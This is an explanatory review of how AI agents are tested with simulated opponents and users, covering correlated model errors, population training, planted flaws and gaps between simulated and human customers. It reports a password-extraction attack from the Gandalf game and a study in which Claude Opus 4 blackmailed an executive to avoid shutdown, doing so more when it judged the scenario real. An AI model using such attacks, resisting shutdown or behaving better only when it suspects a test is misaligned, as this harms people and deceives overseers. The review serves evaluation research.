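Hu and colleagues' agents all came from one team's code. Agents written by different teams might disagree more, in which case cross-play between runs of the same program would make coordination look better than it is. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. They wrote 22 versions of the training program that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. Half the versions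 produced agents too weak to be worth testing.

For the other 11, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for anyone who can write only one version, but the result covers one game and one underlying learning algorithm. A single team also chose all the variations, and independent teams might interpret the method in ways that team did not think of.

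Cross-play can't expose a flaw that every training run produces, however much the runs differ in other ways. The Hanabi agents used different signalling conventions, but they could all have misjudged the same rare arrangement of cards, and pairing them with each other would not have revealed it.

### Copies that agree because they are identical

Language models can coordinate with copies of themselves without joint training. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models played single-round games against copies of themselves. Each copy knew it was playing the same model but could not communicate with it. The researchers rotated the labels of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination.

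Each pair of copies received a score from −1 to 1, where 1 is the best joint result the game allows, 0 is the result at the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and −1 is the worst joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Two of the smaller, openly available models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in games where both players gain by taking the same cooperative action.

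The results were very different in games where the players do better by choosing different actions. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies reasoned the same way and made the same choice. Randomising would have helped, but if two copies each choose action A with probability *p*, they end up with different actions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. To do better, they need some difference between them, such as different roles.

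A test against copies can therefore make a model look better or worse at coordination than it would be with a different partner. Sinishaw and colleagues did not pair different models or hide that the players were identical, so their results do not show how much of the coordination came from the players being identical. Some of it may have come from options that are obvious choices for any model. Having different models play the same games would separate the two explanations.

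### Different models, same mistakes

Using another company's model as the opponent removes the most obvious source of shared flaws, but models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to about 12,000 others. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

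When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess probably comes from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

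Comparing accurate models is tricky because they agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA measures how much more two models agree than unrelated models with the same accuracies would. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose with accuracy, even though they compared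 only models from different developers.

Shared flaws also affect language models that act as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate in a multiple-choice version of the test. In a simulated match, a judge like this could overlook a flaw even after an opponent had exposed it.

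All these figures come from quiz questions, so they are only indirect evidence about simulated opponents. Two models that give the same wrong answer in a quiz may not overlook the same exploit in a negotiation. The figures do show that using models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent.

### When ten opponents are no better than one

Shared mistakes can make a large group of opponents far less useful than it seems. Suppose ten opponents test an agent, and each would miss half of its flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is

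0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that a shared cause hides 30% of the flaws from every opponent. Each opponent misses about 29% of the remaining flaws, independently of the others. Each one still misses half of all flaws, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.286 = 0.50. But the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is now

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.286¹⁰ ≈ 0.30, or about 30%.

Testing any single opponent would give the same result in both cases. Adding another 90 opponents of the same kind would leave the share of flaws that every opponent misses at 30%, but adding one that also misses half of all flaws and doesn't have the shared cause would cut it to 15%.

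Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes may not explain all of the difference.

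Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that measuring how often pairs of opponents fail together isn't enough to estimate the risk that all of them miss the same flaw. Suppose that, for each flaw, either exactly one of three opponents misses it or all three do, and that the four possible outcomes are equally likely. Each opponent misses half the flaws and each pair misses a quarter together, as if they failed independently. Yet all three miss a quarter of the flaws together, compared with an eighth under independence. If instead either none or exactly two of the opponents miss each flaw, again with four equally likely outcomes, the figures for individuals and pairs are unchanged, but the three never all miss the same flaw.

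Chen also measured the gap on 330 maths problems. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise results predicted 2.1%. With only 17 problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, and any errors in the answer key would inflate the measured rate. Counting the cases directly is the only reliable way to learn how often a whole group fails together.

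How much shared blind spots matter depends on how the opponents' findings are used. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models by majority vote and got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If a program can verify a finding, as when an exploiter wins a game of Go, one successful opponent is enough and the others' failures don't matter. If the only check is the opinion of similar models, they may outvote the one that was right.

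### Choosing opponents that fail differently

A developer choosing among several models would like ones that fail on different problems. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to estimate this without knowing how the models were built. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text, as one would to save disk space. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the answers share patterns. They then corrected for how often each character appears, so that the measure would reflect the order of the characters.

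They compared these distances with the models' mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. The measure of shared mistakes, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared mistakes, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different. The method could therefore help a developer choose between candidates, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce.

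### Building a population of best responses

Developers can also train opponents to cover one another's gaps. Policy-space response oracles, a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by repeatedly adding agents to a population. In each round, it fills in a payoff table for the current population and finds the table's equilibrium mixture. An oracle, meaning any procedure that returns a best response, then trains a new agent against that mixture, and the method adds this agent to the population.

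Suppose a rock-paper-scissors population starts with one agent that always plays rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between the two is all paper, and scissors joins next. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is one third of each. No new agent can profit against that mixture, so the process stops, whereas naive self-play would keep cycling.

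In a large game, if the learning algorithm has trouble discovering a certain kind of strategy, every agent in the population will lack it. A group that trains together can also share a convention as easily as a pair can. When Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi, those agents still coordinated poorly with partners from outside the population.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, was trained in a league of agents with different roles. The main agents played against everyone, including past versions, and more often against opponents they struggled to beat. One kind of exploiter agent trained only to beat the current main agents, while another looked for weaknesses across the whole league. When DeepMind compared smaller leagues with and without exploiters, those with exploiters were harder to exploit. But all the agents began by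 imitating human games and learned in similar ways, so they could still have shared blind spots.

### Searching for variety as well as strength

Dharna and colleagues tried to widen the search by having a language model write the agents as computer programs. A small change to a neural network usually gives a similar strategy, whereas a language model can replace the whole strategy in one step. Their most developed method keeps an archive of programs for each side. The language model is given some of these programs and their results, and writes a new one. The new program is added if it differs enough from its nearest neighbours in the archive. Otherwise it competes with the most similar program, and the better of the two stays.

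They tested the method on a game called Gandalf, in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model. There are seven levels of defence. Levels 3 and 4 check the model's replies for the password, levels 5 and 6 check the attacker's requests, and level 7 combines all four checks. Every search beat the first two levels. The table gives the median success rate on the others over four runs:

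| Search rewards | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety and strength | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Variety only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Strength only | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Neither (no feedback) | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback on results mattered much more than variety. Variety helped most at level 6, where an attacker has to disguise its request. One successful attacker claimed to have misheard a nonsense word and asked what it might have been, and the model suggested the password.

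Level 7 shows a limit of collecting varied specialists. For each kind of check, the archives contained an attacker that could get past it, but no single attacker could get past all of them at once. All the attackers also came from one language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a language model helped determine which ones counted as new. A varied archive is therefore no more likely than a narrow one to contain attacks that Claude would never generate.

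Separate searches can also converge on similar behaviour. Digital Red Queen, a 2026 project, has a language model evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program has to beat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds, the programs performed better against human-written programs that had played no part in the evolution, but programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike. They may have converged on sound play, but the runs are then less useful as independent checks on one another.

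### Testing with held-out opponents

The human-written Core War programs were held-out opponents, which researchers use only for testing. If an agent does well against its training opponents but badly against held-out ones, the gap measures how much it depends on familiar opponents. In Hanabi, the plain self-play agents scored over 21 points lower, out of 25, with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones.

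Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, provides ready-made tests of this kind. Researchers train a group of agents in one of its games, then place some of them among agents they have never met. In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues proposed a simpler test based on repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 43 programs from past tournaments as opponents. They measured an agent's average winnings and, more usefully for finding flaws, how much the most damaging opponent in the set could win from it.

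Held-out opponents are useful only if they come from a different source than the agent being tested. Dharna and colleagues had no established set of opponents for comparing their methods on a simulated game of tag, so they pooled programs from all their methods with a few written by people. This made the comparison fairer, but most of the pool still came from the same language model. A held-out set also becomes less useful if developers keep choosing the version of the agent that does best against it, because they are then in effect training on it.

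### Planting known flaws

Held-out opponents show that an agent has a weakness, but they don't measure what share of its weaknesses the simulation finds. To estimate that share, researchers can plant flaws. They might make one wall in a simulated warehouse passable, or train a negotiating agent to accept any offer that contains a certain phrase. A separate team then runs its usual simulations without knowing what to look for.

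Suppose the team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws. The detection rate is 60%, although with so few flaws the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If the same search also finds six genuine flaws, a rough estimate of the total is 6 / 0.6 = 10, which leaves four still hidden. Running the test with several kinds of opponent would also show how many flaws they all miss, which Chen proved no pairwise comparison can reveal.

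The estimate is reliable only if genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and they are probably harder to find. People can plant only flaws they can imagine, and the most worrying blind spots are ones nobody has thought of. Real flaws discovered later make a better test. For instance, the versions of KataGo from before it was trained against the ring attack are still public, so researchers could check whether a new method finds that attack without hints.

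Some published results come close to measuring a detection rate. In small games, for example, Timbers and colleagues' exploiters won nearly as much as a perfect opponent would have. In Gandalf, the searches with feedback got past six of the seven levels. Both results come from small, well-understood problems, where researchers either knew the exact answer or had built the defences themselves. Neither result shows what share of a large agent's flaws the same methods would find.

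## Do results from simulated matches hold when people take part?

Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent on thousands of simulated customers. The agent completes 75% of its tasks, but it refunds any order if the customer claims to be a store manager. The company might conclude that the deployed agent has this flaw, that real customers will exploit it, and that the agent will complete about 75% of real customers' tasks. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. The deployed agent may have the flaw even if no customer ever thinks of posing as a manager, and its completion rate with real customers may still be far from 75%.

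### Is the flaw real?

Of the three claims, the easiest to check is that a flaw exists, because one clear reproduction outside the simulation is enough. A person playing without a computer's help captured rings of stones from Go programs, and attacks that GPT-Red had practised in a simulation worked on a real vending-machine agent. Both flaws were in the target agents, so they remained when the opponent or surroundings changed.

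A flaw found in simulation may not appear outside it. Box surfing in hide-and-seek relied on impossible physics, so no physical robot could copy it. A flaw may also disappear if a company changes the agent's instructions or tools before release, so the company needs to reproduce the flaw on the version that customers will use.

### What the public found in OpenAI Five

Whether people find a flaw depends on how they search for one. In April 2019, OpenAI ran a large test by letting the public play for four days against OpenAI Five, a program it had trained to play Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. The program had just beaten OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI ran the test because it knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program but did not know how far this was true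 of the new one.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 human teams. These wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play began. Without those games, OpenAI Five still won 99.0%, with 4,075 wins and 42 losses.

Only 29 teams won any games against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot. One of them won ten and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reports that the ten wins were consecutive and that the team consistently used split-pushing, attacking different parts of the map separately instead of fighting as a group. Luck is a poor explanation for this streak. The teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat, and a team with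 that chance in each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts.

The team had probably found a strategy that OpenAI Five handled badly, although the players may also have been exceptionally strong. If OG would normally beat that team, then OpenAI Five, OG and the team would form a cycle like the one between KataGo, its exploiter and human amateurs. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*, a newsletter article, quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that nobody found the easily executed exploits found in hand-written game programs. The ten wins are compatible with this statement, since a weakness that one team in 3,000 can exploit repeatedly is still a weakness, but a hard one to exploit.

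The public matches are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do. A trained exploiter can play far more than 7,257 games against a frozen target, while each human team had only four days. The program also supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so players could not try strategies that needed the others. And people can quickly learn an exploit they would not have discovered themselves, as happened in Go after they saw the exploiter's games.

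### Human and language-model strategies in Colonel Blotto

People also use strategies that simulated opponents rarely try. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of a Colonel Blotto game in which two presidential candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Every strategy played every other once. The first tournament contained only human strategies, the second added some from language models, and the third had 207 of each.

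Human strategies took the top ten places in both mixed tournaments. In the third tournament, they won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models' strategies. The published scores imply that human strategies won about 58% of their matches and the models' strategies about 42%, counting a tie as half a win.

Many of the models' strategies divided the trips almost equally. About 27% of the models' strategies gave more than 11 trips to only one state, compared with 7% of the human strategies. Nearly half of the human strategies gave more than 11 trips to exactly five states, which is enough to win if all five succeed. The best of these also made a few trips to the other states, and so won any that an opponent had neglected.

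The 26 models differed widely, which the overall result does not show. Strategies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 averaged between 268 and 294 points out of a possible 413, while the human average works out at about 238. The strongest models therefore outscored the average participant but not the best participants. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the tournament does not show that people would beat current models. The participants were volunteers recruited mainly through YouTube and social networks.

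As in Axelrod's tournaments, a strategy's score depended on its opponents. Human strategies with more than 11 trips to each of eight states won an average of 4.36 states per match against other people, but 5.62 when half the opponents were language models. Only about three people submitted such strategies in each tournament, but the difference follows from the arithmetic. Making 12 trips to each of eight states wins seven or eight states against an opponent who splits trips almost equally, but loses by five states to four against one who makes 18 trips to each of five states. A developer who tested the strategy mostly against language models would see large wins and could easily miss that it narrowly loses to a common human strategy.

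### Why a strong player can be a poor partner

Playing an equilibrium strategy protects an agent from unusual opponents in two-player zero-sum games, but not from unusual partners in cooperative games. An agent that has trained only with a near-perfect partner may rely on that partner to do its share at exactly the right moment.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, paired AI agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, because their training had suited them to partners who played as they did. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, generally did better with people.

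Scores alone may not show whether people want to work with an agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play the card game with both an agent that followed hand-written rules and one trained with Other-Play, which prevents some private conventions. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The participants clearly preferred the rule-based partner and disliked the learned one.

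Training with more varied partners has helped agents cooperate with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained several self-play agents separately and saved versions from different stages of training. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all these versions, including the unskilled early ones. In Overcooked, the new agent scored higher with people than an ordinary self-play agent, and people preferred it. It also did better than an agent trained with a model of human play, so developers may not always need recordings of people to train an agent that can cooperate with them.

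Varied surroundings may serve a similar purpose. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner across a huge number of automatically generated kitchens. These agents also cooperated better with people than agents trained by competing methods did. A habit that suits one partner in one kitchen is of little use when the kitchen keeps changing, so the agents probably had to learn more general ways of working together.

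Self-play does not always produce poor partners. OpenAI Five trained only in teams of its own copies, but it could play alongside people, and OpenAI was surprised by how well this worked. This is only OpenAI's impression, and the 99.4% win rate covers only games against people. Dota 2 may also be more forgiving than Overcooked, where two cooks who misread each other can completely block a narrow kitchen.

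### When people replace simulated customers

A language model playing a customer has to match human behaviour in many more ways than a simulated board-game opponent does, including what it reveals, how it reacts to mistakes and when it gives up. Many tests of customer-service agents use tau-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer makes requests and the agent looks up or changes records in a database. A program then checks whether the database is correct and, where the task requires it, whether the agent gave the customer the right information.

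In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked these simulated users on the benchmark's retail tasks. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point difference could easily decide which of two agents looks better, so results from different simulated users are not comparable.

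The researchers then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The researchers had run each task five times in simulation and chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate over the 18 tasks was 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

Those averages are fairly close, but only because larger errors partly cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such differences with a calibration error:

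error = Σ_i w_i × |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i and s_i are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

How the researchers chose the tasks may explain part of the error at the hardest level. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, and will then probably do better in later conversations, whether the customer is a person or a model. Running the simulated conversations again on the chosen tasks would remove this effect. Task selection is a less convincing explanation for the error at 60%, because that rate is close to the average for all the retail tasks.

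The simulated customers also represented some groups of speakers better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated success rate of 50% was close to the real average for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second.

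Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with Kenyan and Nigerian participants in between. These comparisons are less certain because each group had only about 40 people, or roughly 27 conversations at each difficulty level. Even if the simulated customers were perfect, chance alone would produce an error of about six or seven points.

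Failures with people also had different causes from failures in simulation. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the customer alone responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% in simulation. Human customers misunderstood tasks or left out parts of them. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it deal with confused customers.

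### An easier test than real customers give

A larger comparison found that most simulated customers made the agent look better than it was. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people complete 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer.

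The simulated customers were more polite than people, volunteered more information and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. If a customer's first message includes their name, email address and order number, the test doesn't show whether the agent can ask for them. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers, so replacing an old simulated user with a newer model may not make the simulation more realistic.

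Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that it scored as successes. Neither judgement is reliable on its own, because the benchmark may fail a reasonable solution that its designers did not foresee, and a customer may be happy with a refund that broke the company's rules. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to detect the refund flaw in the opening example.

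### Can better simulated users predict human results?

One possible improvement is to check whether the simulated user follows its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven models as customers in 375 tasks from the tau-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken at least one of its instructions.

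The simulated customers most often broke their instructions by giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed the agent's success rate, but it reduced the agent's tool calls in successful conversations by about one on average, so the agent did less of the work that the task was meant to test. Customers can also behave very differently and still produce the same score. On the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 73.7%.

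Jain and Sandhu acknowledge that following instructions differs from behaving like a person. The human customers in Seshadri and colleagues' study often failed to carry out their tasks correctly, so a simulated customer that always followed instructions would be unrealistic in that respect. Following instructions reliably makes a test repeatable, but realism matters when the score is meant to predict results with people.

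In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) aimed for realism and found better agreement with people. They collected 909 conversations in which people used nine language models for maths tutoring or for writing a document. They gave GPT-4o profiles of these users, had it repeat the conversations, and compared the ratings of the assistants. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Adding the profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

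These figures support using simulated users for a rough comparison of assistants, especially since a simulated tutoring conversation cost $0.09 and a human one $5.33. But the researchers extracted each simulated user's profile from the real person's conversation, which would not exist before a human test. The correlations also describe only the order of 27 groups of conversations, each combining one assistant with one level of difficulty or type of document. They do not show that the simulated ratings were accurate, or that the method would uncover a rare flaw. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two activities as narrow. Tutoring and writing differ from handling refunds, where a customer may have a reason to mislead the agent.

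Simulated people can match a general pattern and still get the details wrong. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, then had language models repeat the tasks using the same people's profiles. The models matched people's decisions about whether to buy something well, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrongly predicted purchases lower the score. But a model chose the same product as the person whose profile it was given only about 2% of the time. The F1 score may also overstate how well the models predicted purchases, because always predicting a purchase would score 0.9 if 82% of the people bought something.

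### When an agent recognises a test

Even a perfect simulated customer would give misleading results if the agent behaved differently in tests than with real customers. A Go program cannot distinguish a test from an important match, but a language model may detect a test from clues such as an invented company name, an implausibly neat dilemma or an unusually polite customer.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models transcripts of both kinds and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that if it saw one transcript of each kind, it would give the test the higher probability 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

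A model's ability to recognise a test affects the results only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In one version, they asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

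This comparison doesn't prove that recognising a test caused the better behaviour. The researchers did not control whether the model concluded it was being tested, and the reasoning that led it to suspect a test may also have made it less likely to blackmail anyone. But if recognition does improve behaviour, failure rates measured in simulation will be too low, especially in the least realistic tests. They could also be too high, if a model takes risks because it believes nobody can be hurt.

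One way to check whether an agent behaves differently when it sees signs of a test is to compare its behaviour on invented requests with its behaviour on requests from real use, which contain fewer such signs. Another is to vary the signs while leaving the task unchanged. If the agent grants fewer improper refunds when the company's name sounds invented, the simulation understates how often it would grant them in real use.

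### From a simulated flaw to its frequency in real use

The company in the opening example can use simulation for its main strength, searching through far more conversations than people could hold. Once the search finds the refund flaw, the company should save the conversations that triggered it and replay the attack against the version of the agent it plans to release. If 40 of 50 attempts succeed, the flaw is real, and a customer who knows the attack can expect it to work most of the time.

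A small study with people can then test both whether they can use the flaw and whether they would discover it. The company might tell 15 participants about the weakness and ask them to obtain an improper refund in their own words, using invented orders. If most succeed, the attack doesn't depend on the simulated customer's exact wording. Another 60 participants would receive ordinary tasks and a small reward for each refund, but no hint about the flaw. If none of them finds it, the true discovery rate among similar people is probably below 5%. (When an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.)

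The same study can check the agent's overall score. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the ranking changes when people take part, the company should not rely on the simulated one. The participants should also vary in age and dialect, since an average over one group can hide poor results for another.

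Neither the simulation nor the study shows how often customers will use the flaw, because the company chose the situations in both. Estimating that rate requires records of real use, perhaps from a limited release. Suppose the company has a million conversations and a program flags 2,000 of them as possible cases. Reviewers read 200 of those and find 120 genuine cases, which suggests about 1,200 among the 2,000.

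The program will have missed some cases, so the reviewers also need to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 5,000 and find no cases, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which would be roughly 600 more cases in the million. The company can then estimate about 1,200 to 1,800 cases per million conversations, with some further uncertainty from the flagged sample. It should repeat the estimate whenever it changes the agent, and sooner if customers begin to share the trick, because a flaw few people would discover alone can spread quickly once somebody explains it.
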